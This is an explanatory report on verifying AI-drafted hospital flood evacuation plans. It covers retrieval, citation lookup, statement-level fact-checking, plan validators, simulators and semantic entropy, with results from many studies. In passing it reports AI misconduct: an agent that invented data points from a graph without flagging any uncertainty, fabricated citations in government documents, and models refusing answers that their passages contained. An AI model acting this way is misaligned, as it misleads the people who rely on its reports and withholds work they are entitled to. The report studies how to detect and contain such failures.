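Most recent studies find a large improvement when the model is given reference documents. Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use*, gave ChatGPT one internal hospital document and told it to use nothing else when answering hip-replacement patients. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model reviewed the same 213 prescriptions with and without reference information. The table lists both studies alongside three of those above.

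| Study | What it counts | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues | Answers with hallucinated content, five models | 42% | 4% |
| *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* | Prescriptions with a hallucination in the review | 19.7% | 4.7% |
| Donner and colleagues | Answers with a hallucination | 38% | 10% |
| Vach and colleagues | Wrong answers, GPT-4o-mini | 32.9% | 15.3% |
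| Kim and colleagues | Answers not rated factual, GPT-4o | 32% | 38% |

The fall from 42% to 4% is the best case because Vollmer and colleagues took their questions from the guideline itself, so an answer always existed, and the search put the right passage in the top five results 92% of the time. An AI judge scored the answers because the human experts could tell with 98.5% accuracy which had used the guideline. The prescription study's design is useful for planners because it shows new errors as well as removed ones. Reference information eliminated hallucinations in 33 prescriptions and introduced a hallucination in one.

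Kim and colleagues found the opposite effect because their search worked badly. Eighteen medical experts judged only 21.8% of the retrieved passages relevant, and for 31% of questions they judged none relevant. The questions also covered established medicine that strong models have already learned. Retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on medical question sets by 2.6 points, and better searching and filtering recovered most of the loss but produced no gain. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites another study, on antibiotics to prevent heart infection, in which retrieval made two of three models less accurate.

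The choice of documents can matter more than the decision to use retrieval. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about cancer research published after its training data ended. The model answered 76.3% of the questions correctly without documents, 55.3% with general guidelines, 97.4% with a specialist database and 89.5% with both.

Retrieval should help more with a flood plan than with a medical exam, because so much of the plan concerns a single hospital. As Kim and colleagues advise, the hospital should still test this by running the same questions with and without retrieval, and repeat the test whenever the model, search method or documents change. Even a 4% error rate would be far above the 0.033% limit for critical statements.

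### Where the remaining errors come from

When a statement turns out to be wrong, the log of retrieved passages helps locate the error. If the right passage is in the reference set but not in the log, the search failed. If the passage is in the log, the error came from the model, which may have left the passage unused or cited it and contradicted it.

Search failures cause most of the errors in most tests. They caused 80% of the wrong answers that Vach and colleagues examined. Misreading caused 16%, and one of those errors concerned the age limit for skull surgery after a stroke. Zhang and colleagues found that search failures often made up more than half of all errors. Using keyword search, repairing tables and rewording questions can all help.

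When a model ignores relevant passages, the resulting errors are easier to overlook because they tend to be omissions. GPT-4o cited fewer than half of the relevant passages that Kim and colleagues' search found. When it didn't cite a relevant passage, it included the required fact 58.8% of the time, compared with 63.2% when it had no documents. Filtering out irrelevant passages helps with this problem.

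A model can badly misread a document even when the search is perfect. Bhave and colleagues asked an agent running on GPT-5.4 to read data points off a published graph. The agent skipped some points, made up others and did not flag any uncertainty, so someone had to read the points by hand. Planners should type the values from important graphs and scanned drawings into the reference set themselves.

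### Questions that no document answers

Better searching doesn't help if the reference documents don't contain the answer, and even authoritative guidelines can have gaps. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, models sometimes declined to answer because the guideline excerpts lacked basic facts, such as which cells HIV infects.

Gaps in the reference set and the search matter because the model may guess when it has no passage to work from. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reference set covers 160 of the flood plan's 200 statements, and the search finds the right passage for 144 of them. The model misreports six of those 144. For the 56 statements without a passage, it reports the gap in 42 cases and guesses in the other 14, so there are more than twice as many guesses as misreadings.

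The system therefore needs an abstention rule that makes it withhold a statement when the passages are insufficient and list what is missing. Models can follow such a rule. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was required to answer only from its passages. When the passages were true but irrelevant, the model abstained in all 147 runs. However, it also withheld answers it could have given correctly without passages. With ordinary retrieved passages, it was about six points less accurate than with none, mainly because the search sometimes failed to find the relevant text.

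Zhang and colleagues found that when Claude Opus 4 worked without documents, 97.2% of its errors on one set of questions were fabrications. When it was given guidelines that fitted the questions poorly, it made more errors overall, but only 35.2% were fabrications. Of these errors, another 57.7% were justified refusals, and 7% were refusals even though the passages contained the answer.

A hospital has to test abstention separately, using questions that it knows the reference documents cannot answer. *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models* evaluated only questions with an answer in the sources, and says that abstention still needs testing before clinical use.

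Each blank should become a task for a named person. If the draft reads "No source gives the load limit of the east lift", the facilities manager finds the figure and adds a signed, dated record of it to the reference set. If nobody can find the figure, the plan has to work without that lift.

### When the reference itself is wrong

A model that follows its sources also copies their mistakes. Bhave and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory ran into this problem while using AI agents to write test cases for TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion plant. Tritium can seep through structural materials, so misjudging how much they hold affects safety.

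The developer gave an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 a published paper about tritium in an irradiated ceramic and asked it to implement the paper's model. Radiation creates defects that trap tritium, and heat repairs the defects and releases it. The equation for trapped tritium needs a term −kC for this release, where C is the concentration of trapped tritium and k is the release rate. The agent left the term out, reproducing an omission in the paper, so the simulation overestimated the trapped tritium and did not respond properly to the repair of defects.

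Bhave and colleagues report that adversarial human review, in which reviewers actively look for faults, and extensive testing exposed the error, which automated checks alone did not catch. They describe the flaw in the paper as an omission in one place and an ambiguity in another. Either way, comparing the code with the paper could easily have missed the error. The reviewers could catch it because they could reason beyond the paper. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often review and testing catch such errors.

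Telling the model to watch for bad references is a weak substitute for choosing good ones. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which the correct answer had been replaced with a plausible wrong one, and found that prompting them to abstain failed. A sufficiency check, which tests whether the references contain enough information to answer the question, also misses such errors because a passage with a wrong number still gives a complete answer.

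The flood plan also needs evidence from outside its documents. Someone who walks through intensive care will count 16 beds where the register lists 12, and records from the last flood may show that the east ramp flooded when the water was still well below 4.2 metres. The hospital can't check all 200 statements this way, so it should start with the critical premises that the most other statements depend on.

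## Checking each statement against the references

After the model drafts the flood plan, the hospital has to check which of the 200 statements the reference set supports. This reference-based check should start with looking up every source the draft cites, because that step takes the least work.

### Looking up the cited sources

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it 16 days later. At least 10% of its academic references were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). ITWeb credits the discovery to the news outlet News24. The responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that the policy included AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified. According to Scroll.in, this was the first time a government had withdrawn a document over AI hallucinations.

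A similar problem came up in a US federal court that August. The Department of Health and Human Services had issued funding notices that required teen pregnancy programmes to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), the judge wrote that the notices cite studies that appear either not to exist or not to support the claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". According to a declaration from the plaintiffs' side, quoted in the opinion, five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be invented, and three had titles resembling those of articles in other journals. In a preliminary ruling, the court blocked the new policy while the lawsuit continues. The citations were only one of several reasons for the ruling, and the judge did not find that a language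 model had written them.

A planner can learn more from the three near-misses, because someone who searched for a similar title would have found a real article and might have stopped there. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the real articles did not support the claims either. One article measured sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but the notices cited it for a claim about adolescents' decisions.

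The lookup therefore has to match the title, authors, publication and year together. Software can do most of this for published sources. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a pipeline that searches three catalogues of scholarly work, CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and assigns each match a confidence level. For the hospital's own documents, the software only has to check the pointer already attached to each statement.

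Staff should look up every reference rather than a sample. Fortune (2026) reports that the vast majority of research papers with fabricated citations contain only one or two of them, among several dozen real ones. If two of 40 references are invented, someone who checks five at random has only a 24% chance of finding at least one.

A source can also exist but not support the statement it is cited for. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in real legal briefs and tested whether models could find them. OpenAI's GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught all the non-existent cases and 97.1% of the cases cited under the wrong name. It caught 84.0% of the real cases cited for something they did not decide, and 82.6% of the misquotations. It also found more than ten citation errors that human lawyers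 had made years earlier.

But GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of the wrong page references, because free legal databases often leave out the official page numbers. A hospital can avoid this problem by keeping page and section numbers in the text of its reference documents. Liu and colleagues do not give a false alarm rate in their summary, so it is unclear how many correct citations a clerk would have to recheck. The test also contained far more errors than ordinary briefs would. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) presents the full benchmark, in which 1,107 of 4,499 citations were wrong.

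### Splitting the draft into statements

Checking most statements in a plan takes more than a lookup. VeriFact, a well-documented system from Stanford, checks such statements by comparing text about a patient with that patient's medical records. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (*VeriFact*, 2025) tested it on 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by clinicians and some by a language model. Three clinicians labelled each statement.

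The software first splits the text into statements, either whole sentences or single claims. Single claims are usually better for a plan, because a sentence that makes two claims can be right about one and wrong about the other. In VeriFact, splitting text into claims produced about 2.2 times as many statements as splitting it into sentences.

Some sentences aren't statements. When Chung and colleagues split the clinicians' summaries by sentence, 19.8% of the results could not be true or false. Many were fragments or vague notes, and others were questions or instructions. When a language model rewrote the text as single claims, the share fell to 0.4%. A flood plan is full of instructions, so the hospital has to extract the facts that each one relies on. For example, "Load the ambulances at the east ramp until the river reaches 3.6 metres" assumes that ambulances can get to the ramp and that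 it stays dry until the river reaches that height. Staff can check both assumptions against documents, and use rules and simulation to judge whether the instruction itself is wise.

Splitting can also create errors. One hospital summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound, followed by several conditions that the tests had ruled out. VeriFact produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound can't detect. Someone should therefore check a sample of the statements against the original text for added or missing claims.

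Next, each statement needs the context it lost. "It holds two beds" has to become "The east lift holds two beds". Keeping conditions matters even more than replacing pronouns. If the draft reads "Above 3.6 metres, ambulances use the north entrance", leaving out the height changes the rule. Each statement should also be labelled with its place in the draft, its severity class and the statements that depend on it, so that staff can trace the consequences of an error.

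### Finding the passages and judging the statement

The checker should run a new search for each statement instead of reusing the passages the model had when writing the draft. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, compared both methods on answers about cancer treatment, and the new searches caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms. In VeriFact, the number of retrieved facts mattered more than any other setting, and results were still improving at 50 facts, the most the hardware allowed. Vladika and colleagues settled on only seven passages because more added noise. The length of the retrieved text helps explain this difference, since VeriFact retrieved single facts or sentences and Vladika and colleagues retrieved passages of about 512 tokens.

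The judge then decides whether the passages entail the statement, meaning the statement must be true if the passages are. This is stricter than asking whether the two are consistent. The passage "The east lift was inspected in May" is consistent with the statement "The east lift can carry a ventilated patient", but does not entail it. The judge can return three verdicts, shown here with invented examples.

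| Verdict | Example from the flood plan | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "Intensive care is on the second floor." The site drawings agree. | The statement goes to expert review with the passage attached. |
| Contradicted | "The emergency generator stands on the roof." The drawings show it in the basement. | The facilities manager corrects it, and staff recheck everything that depends on it. |
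| Not covered | "The contractor can send six ambulances within an hour." No document gives a number. | The emergency planner gets written confirmation or removes the statement. |

If the passages back only part of a statement, the checker should split it again or treat it as unsupported.

Statements that no document covers can be hard to recognise because nothing contradicts them. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a benchmark of 3,396 claims about court decisions, includes claims of this kind. Some mention a relevant precedent the court never cited or an argument it never addressed, and others add a plausible detail, such as the length of a defendant's sentence. A flood plan could similarly give a believable date for the last lift inspection when no document records one.

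VeriFact separated supported statements from the rest fairly well, but it often labeled statements "not supported", meaning contradicted or only partly supported, when the clinicians had labeled them "not addressed". Merging the two labels raised agreement on the clinicians' own summaries by 10% to 15%. A hospital can therefore use software to flag statements, but a person should decide whether the documents contradict a flagged statement or don't mention it.

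A person should also make the correction. Vladika and colleagues' system rewrote the facts it judged false and then the whole answer. On 40 real patient cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on a patient's treatment, half of the answers improved but 7.5% got worse. When the system wrongly judged a correct fact false, it replaced it with a wrong one 17% of the time. In a plan, this would add an error to text that staff believed they had just checked.

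### Support precision and coverage

The verdicts give a score for the draft as a whole, and a list of required contents gives another:

support precision = supported statements / all statements

coverage = required items present / all required items

The 2023 method FActScore popularized support precision. It split generated biographies into facts and checked them against Wikipedia. Current systems use the same basic idea with medical records or guidelines as the reference, but FActScore's results are too old to describe current models.

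A plan can have high support precision and still omit people who need to be evacuated, because deleting an unsupported statement raises the score. Suppose 190 of the flood plan's 200 statements (95%) are supported, and the plan includes all 40 items on the hospital's list. If the planner deletes the ten unsupported statements, support precision rises to 100%. But if one of the ten was the only statement about how dialysis patients leave the building, coverage falls to 39 of 40, and the plan now fails the hospital's acceptance limits.

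The two measures can also rank authors differently. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compared consent documents written by language models with those written by physicians. The models' documents scored higher for covering the required elements but were less faithful to the patients' records. Their main risk was presenting a medically plausible inference as an established fact about the patient. The physicians' documents were more likely to describe risks or alternative treatments inadequately.

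Software can help measure coverage if people write the list of required facts. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians listed the key facts that a hospital summary should contain, and several language models voted on whether each was present. The models' majority agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 81%, compared with 67% for a single expert. People should write the list before they see the draft, because otherwise they may overlook the same facts that the draft omits. They should also define what counts as present. For example, a plan that only refers to an annex for dialysis patients does not cover them if the annex is missing.

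### Software and people as judges

Exact matching is the simplest way to check numbers, names and dates. Software takes a value such as "4.2 metres" from the statement and looks for it in the passage. This needs little computation and gives the same result every time, but it will flag "two beds" if the document has "2 beds" unless someone has standardised the numbers and units. It may also accept a wrong height because the passage gives 4.2 metres for another ramp, so the match has to include what the number describes.

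People can do the same matching when the wording varies. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, evaluators confirmed that each value in a model's explanation, such as a heart rate of 120, appeared in the patient's record. They also looked for social details that the model might have inferred, such as homelessness.

A small entailment model is trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailing, contradicting or neither. It can run on a hospital's own computers, so confidential documents stay inside the building, and it needs little enough computing power to check every draft. It is also riskier without local testing, because the evidence from VeriFact and from Vladika and colleagues comes from much larger models, whose catch rates don't carry over to a small one.

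A large language model can combine several passages and explain its verdict. It is also fast. *Artificial Authority* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3-mini rated summaries of medical records in 22 seconds each, while physicians took around ten minutes. Its scores agreed closely with the physicians' (an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect). But the scores were for overall qualities such as accuracy and organisation, and a model that judges these reliably can still miss a wrong dose.

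Human checking is slow, and people disagree about the difficult cases. The clinicians who labelled the VeriFact statements spent 1,618 hours on them. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and each judgement took about 2.4 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need about eight hours to check a 200-statement plan.

Clinicians agreed on 88.5% of the claims from model-written summaries, but on only 34.0% of the claims that at least one of them had labelled "not supported". Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the second group excludes every claim that all the clinicians thought was supported. Still, one person's verdict on a doubtful statement is weak evidence, and a critical statement deserves two reviewers.

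### How many errors the judges catch

VeriFact's best verdicts on model-written summaries matched the clinicians' final labels for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Two clinicians agreed on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact performs as well as individual clinicians. This is encouraging, especially as they used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024.

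Agreement is a poor measure of a checker when most statements are correct. If ten of a plan's 200 statements are wrong, a checker that approves everything is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. A checker that catches eight of the ten errors and wrongly flags 19 correct statements is right 89.5% of the time but far more useful. Evaluations therefore have to report the catch rate and false alarm rate separately.

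Vladika and colleagues had GPT-4o split its own answers into facts and check them against guidelines, and medical experts then judged the verdicts.

| Questions | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 78% | 4% |
| Prostate and breast cancer, new questions | 47% | 0% |
| Real tumour-board cases | 46% | 1% |
| Neurology | 52% | 0% |

On every set except the one used for tuning, the checker missed about half of the errors. The tumour-board result is the most relevant to planning, because the guidelines contained no ready-made answer for those patients. These catch rates are imprecise because wrong facts were rare. Hallucinations and inaccuracies together made up about 3% of the 404 facts in the new questions. The false alarm rates were low, though, so a flag from this checker usually deserves attention.

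The 80% hallucination detection rate in the paper's abstract comes from MedGemma 27B on the tuning questions. A different model, GPT-4o, detected 25% of the hallucinations in the tumour-board cases. On the tuning questions, MedGemma caught 83% of all errors, compared with 46% for Gemma 3 27B, its general-purpose counterpart. But the other two medical models did no better than their general counterparts, and OpenBioLLM 70B caught only 33% of errors, compared with 61% for Llama 3 70B. A hospital should therefore test a model before choosing it as a judge, rather than assume that a medical model will do better.

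Technical text can also cause far more false alarms. *Conversational Multi-Agentic Network-Driven Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction With ChatDRex* (Süwer, Bagemihl and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system that helps researchers look for new uses of approved drugs. A language model judged the system's summaries of gene analyses and accepted 30% of them, whereas human experts found 66% correct. If every summary that the judge accepted was correct, it wrongly rejected more than half of the correct ones. In samples of 20 answers from each of the system's other functions, the judge and the experts did not differ significantly, so the problem seems to come from interpreting complicated results.

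Süwer and colleagues also tested whether ChatDRex could detect hallucinations in its own drafts. They wrote ten cases, each with a conclusion that the evidence did not support, such as a claim that the cancer drug imatinib acts on the protein EGFR. The system detected and corrected all ten in most runs. This result is promising, but the test was very small. A checker that detects only 74% of errors would have a 5% chance of detecting all ten, and repeating the same cases doesn't make the sample larger. Every case contained an error, so the test could not measure false alarms.

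### The flood plan's 27 flags

Suppose that ten of the flood plan's 200 statements are wrong, and that the checker catches eight of them but also flags 19 of the 190 correct ones. Its catch rate is then 80% and its false alarm rate is 10%, both within the range of the tests above. Staff receive 27 flags, and eight of them, about 30%, mark actual errors.

In general,

share of flags that are real = ce / (ce + f(1 − e))

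where e is the share of statements that are wrong, c is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate. If a better model reduced the errors from 5% to 1% of statements, only about 7% of the same checker's flags would be real. Staff would then see about 12 false alarms for every real error, and might start dismissing flags without reading them. When the drafts improve, the hospital needs a checker with a lower false alarm rate.

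Even at 30%, the flags save a lot of work. Checking the 27 flagged statements at 2.4 minutes each takes just over an hour, compared with eight hours for all 200, although tracing and correcting the real errors will take longer. Support precision based on the checker's results would be 86.5% (173 of 200), which understates the draft's accuracy, since 95% of its statements are correct.

In this example, the 173 statements that pass still include two errors, so the error rate has fallen from 5% to about 1.2%. One error is "Intensive care has 12 beds", which matches an outdated register. The other is "Ambulances can use the east ramp", which passed because the judge overlooked the words "only below 3.6 metres" in the passage.

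That is not good enough for the 30 critical statements. If 5% of them are wrong and the checker misses a fifth of the errors, there is about a 26% chance that at least one critical error remains, assuming the errors are independent. To meet the hospital's limit of 1% with software alone, the checker would have to catch more than 99% of critical errors. The detection rates in the medical tests above are all well below that.

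The acceptance rules already require a named member of staff to check every critical statement against its source, whether or not the software flags it. If the flags are spread evenly, about four of them concern critical statements, so staff also have to check the other 26 flagged statements. In total, they check about 53 statements, roughly a quarter of the plan.

### Errors that pass even a good check

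References can support each fact in a sentence but not the connection between them. VeriFact detected this kind of error in a summary that read "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock", when the records showed that the patient had been intubated for procedures. It detected the error because it had kept the cause in the claim. If it had split the sentence into "The patient was intubated" and "The patient had worsening septic shock", both claims might have passed and the false cause would not have been checked. The splitter should therefore keep words such as "because", "only", "unless" and "before" with the facts they connect.

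Better splitting can't fix a true statement that misleads by leaving something out. Suppose the plan correctly states that the east lift can carry two beds but omits that the lift stops when the basement floods. A judge that sees only the sentence about capacity will pass it. For critical content, someone should read the source text around the quoted passage and then the whole paragraph of the plan. Attaching the source to each statement makes this quicker, but can also make reviewers more trusting.

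The model that judges the statements may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. In VeriFact, the same model wrote the summaries, split them into statements and judged those statements. Vladika and colleagues also used one model for every step in their main tests, and warn that errors can carry over between steps. If a model has learned something false about how hospital generators work, it may write the error and then accept it when judging. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites a study that found four types of bias in language-model judges.

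Asking the same model to judge a statement several times did little to help. When Vladika and colleagues combined the repeated verdicts, the catch rate fell, although a score that balances catches against false alarms rose slightly.

A different model may help more, but the gain depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the first one's. Suppose two judges each catch 80% of errors. Together they will miss 4% if they miss errors independently, but 20% if they miss the same ones, in which case the second judge adds nothing. The hospital can measure this overlap by comparing which planted errors each judge misses.

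To test whether a judge is working from the documents, staff remove the passage that supports a true statement, make sure no other passage supports it, and run the check again. If the verdict is still "supported", the judge is relying on its training or inventing support, and would probably also accept a false statement that sounds right.

Thresholds cause trouble when developers set them on easy text. Vladika and colleagues adjusted their instructions on the prostate cancer questions. With no worked examples, the checker caught 44% of errors, and 95% of its flags were correct. With four examples, it caught 78%, but only 61% of its flags were correct. That is a reasonable trade-off if missing an error is worse than reading a false alarm. But the catch rate then fell to 47% on new questions, so anyone who had planned around 78% would have missed about half of the errors instead of about a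 fifth.

VeriFact also did worse on summaries that clinicians had written using information missing from the records available to the system. On single claims from those summaries, agreement was 79.2%, even with the two negative labels merged, compared with 88.8% for summaries the model wrote. Chung and colleagues expect a similar decline if people edit a model's draft and add what they know. Hospital staff will edit a flood plan in this way, so they should add the source of each new fact to the reference set and run the check again on the edited version.

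The hospital should set its threshold on its own past plans, including their tables, abbreviations and unfinished sentences, and then measure the catch rate on plans it didn't use for tuning. It can use a different threshold for each severity class. The checker should flag a statement about a drug dose at the slightest doubt, because a pharmacist can resolve a false alarm in a few minutes. The same setting for job titles would give staff too many flags to review.

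## Checking proposed actions with rules, simulation and repeated sampling

The hospital can check in a reference document that its east lift holds two beds, but often no document specifies whether intensive care should leave before the dialysis unit. The hospital has to judge a proposal like this by what would happen if staff followed it. It can check the steps against fixed rules, run them in a simulator, or compare repeated samples from the model.

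### Rules and plan validators

A plan validator is a program that checks a sequence of actions against written rules. The standard language for these rules is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). One PDDL file describes the kinds of objects and the possible actions, and another lists the actual objects, the starting situation and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

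In the flood plan, "Move a ventilated patient by the east lift" could have three preconditions: the lift has power, the patient has portable oxygen, and there is a free space on the ground floor. Suppose the draft tells staff to cut the power to the lifts in step 4 and move the patient in step 6. The validator applies the steps in order and tracks what is true after each. After step 4 the lift has no power, so step 6 fails. VAL, the usual validator for PDDL, also checks that the plan reaches its goal. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains that VAL names the first action whose preconditions fail. Later actions may also fail, so staff have to run the check again after each correction. PDDL can also express safety constraints on the whole sequence, and *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) treats a broken constraint and an unmet precondition as different kinds of failure.

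Models have become much better at writing valid plans. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave several models 360 new planning tasks in PDDL and checked the plans with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planner, but it produced no valid plan for the other 115. Many of the tasks were very hard, so this failure rate is a poor guide to how often a model would fail on a nine-step evacuation, but it is still a good reason to validate even a strong model's plans.

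*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) presented planning tasks in ordinary language, as hospital staff will for most tasks, and used a hidden PDDL version only to check the answers. One group of tasks involved placing hospital patients in suitable beds, some of which were dirty or blocked. With every prompting method, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action that was impossible at that point in the plan. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, so current models should do better.

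In the same test, impossible actions ended 66% of attempts when the model reviewed each action before carrying it out, and 67% when it didn't. The models recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts, so a model may write a plan even if the river would rise too fast for any evacuation order to work. VAL would reject each such plan, but it can't prove that no valid plan exists. Hospital staff who see draft after draft fail for the same reason should ask whether the goal is achievable.

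Software can also apply rules while a plan is running. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies them both before and during execution, for software agents that carry out tasks such as changing airline bookings. The model writes its plan as a graph of steps and conditions. Before the agent acts, a verification program checks that every action's preconditions hold, that the plan can't get stuck, and that no path through it breaks a policy. In one example, the program rejects a plan that cancels a reservation without first checking whether the passenger has already flown. A monitor then checks each action again during execution, because the agent may depart from its plan.

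Across 207 tasks and four models, SOTERIA broke no rules, while the best alternative complied 93% of the time. Perfect compliance is expected, since the monitor blocks any action that breaks a written rule. The more useful result is that SOTERIA completed 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternatives on average, so it did not achieve safety by refusing to act. When the monitor blocked an action, the agent could look up another route in the verified plan.

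*SAGE* (2026) describes a similar check for robots, which blocked 206 actions with unmet preconditions across four models and 38 tasks. The check significantly raised the share of successful steps only for the planner that made the most mistakes. A hospital with a better model should expect the check to block fewer actions, but these could still include using the lift when it has no power.

### Mistakes in the rules

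A validator can approve a dangerous plan if its rules are incomplete. *SPIN* (2026) describes a check for industrial plans that tests whether the steps are numbered correctly, depend only on earlier steps and go to permitted agents. A flood plan could meet all those conditions and still send patients into the basement. A format check takes few resources and is worth running, but nobody should record it as a safety check.

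Rules can also change meaning in translation from ordinary language, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns. In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate 36 rules into formal logic. Its translations were 83% similar to human ones, but this figure compares the text character by character and is not the share of rules translated correctly. Many differences were only in the names of actions, which software could probably correct, but others changed the rule. One rule required someone to give the cook a snack during cooking, and the translation required only that the cook get a snack at some point. The same mistake in a flood plan could turn "A nurse stays with the patient while the lift is moving" into "A nurse is with the patient at some point".

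U-Define translates each formal rule back into ordinary language so that the user can confirm it. In work by He and colleagues, a model also drafted the rules, but the researchers then compared them with the policy by hand, clause by clause. The hospital should check every rule about critical actions in the same way. It should also separate strict rules from preferences, as Lee and colleagues do. "No ventilated patient moves without oxygen" is a strict rule, whereas "Keep patients from the same ward together" is a preference that staff may have to give up. If the validator treats both as strict, it will reject workable plans.

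### Running the plan in a simulator

A plan can follow every rule and still take too long. A simulator shows this by calculating what happens at each step. Engineers call a simulator a digital twin if it closely copies one particular system, such as a company's network or a hospital building.

In an invented example, staff have to move 16 intensive care patients using the east lift, which takes two beds and needs 12 minutes for each round trip. The east ramp floods 80 minutes after the order to leave. Moving everyone takes eight trips and 96 minutes, so the last four patients reach the ramp after it has flooded. A validator would pass this plan unless its rules covered time. A simulator can also show what happens if the dialysis unit needs the same lift, or if one ambulance fails to arrive.

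But the simulator has to start from correct information. If it takes a figure of 12 patients from the outdated bed register, it will calculate six trips and 72 minutes and show that everyone gets out in time. Running it a thousand times will not reveal this mistake. Even with correct inputs, if 100 simulated evacuations with randomly varied conditions all succeed, the failure rate within the simulator could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence).

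A simulator also has to include whatever could go wrong. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes this point about safety filters, which block only the violations that their model of the system can predict. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) reports that accurate simulators are rarely available in cybersecurity, and that a standard one covers only around 20 attacker actions and defences. If a language model proposes a defence that the simulator doesn't include, someone has to add it to the simulator or test it another way.

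### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

If a model has no basis for an answer, it may give a different one each time. Asking the same question several times can reveal this without rules or a simulator. But a model can also express the same answer in different words, so comparing the text would raise too many false alarms.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this problem by grouping the answers by meaning. They generated ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other. They then measured how widely the answers were spread over the groups:

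semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of the answers in each group, or their share of the total probability if the model provides it. Suppose a hospital asks a model ten times where ventilated patients should wait for ambulances. If all ten answers mean the north entrance, the entropy is 0, even if the wording differs. If five mean the north entrance, three the ambulance bay and two the main hall, it is 1.03. The samples have to come from a temperature above zero, because at zero the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

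Semantic entropy scored an average of 0.790 at telling wrong answers from right ones across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models, which included Llama 2, are now very old. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. A hospital could check each step of an evacuation plan this way.

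High entropy is harder to interpret for actions than for facts. A lift has one load limit, but there may be several good places for patients to wait, and a model that alternates between them has made no mistake. Treating low entropy as a sign of correctness is a more serious problem, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, about the same as guessing or worse, and between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. The low scores are almost inevitable, because semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples and these samples all agreed. More surprisingly, larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones. Repeated sampling may therefore catch a smaller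 share of errors as models improve.

Sampling a second model helps because different models rarely repeat each other's mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. These were trivia and science questions, and the overlap could be much larger if both models read the same outdated bed register.

The table shows how the three tests would handle four invented errors.

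| Error in the flood plan | Plan validator | Simulator | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cut the power to the lifts before they move ventilated patients. | Catches it if the rules say that the lift needs power. | Catches it if the simulated lift needs power. | Catches it only if some samples have a different order. |
| Two wards need the same lift at once. | Misses it unless the rules cover time and capacity. | Catches it. | Misses it if the model always schedules them together. |
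| The model invents a meeting point and names a different one each time. | Catches it if the rules list the real meeting points. | Catches it if the simulated site lacks that point. | Catches it. |
| The plan allows for 12 intensive care patients, but there are 16. | Misses it if the starting situation uses the old register. | Misses it if the simulator uses the old register. | Misses it if the model reads the old register every time. |

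### What counts as a hallucinated action

*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a system that combines repeated sampling with outside feedback to plan responses to cyberattacks. A plan might include disconnecting an infected server, copying its hard drive as evidence, wiping it and restoring the data from a backup. The system proposes one action at a time and gives the finished plan to a human operator as advice.

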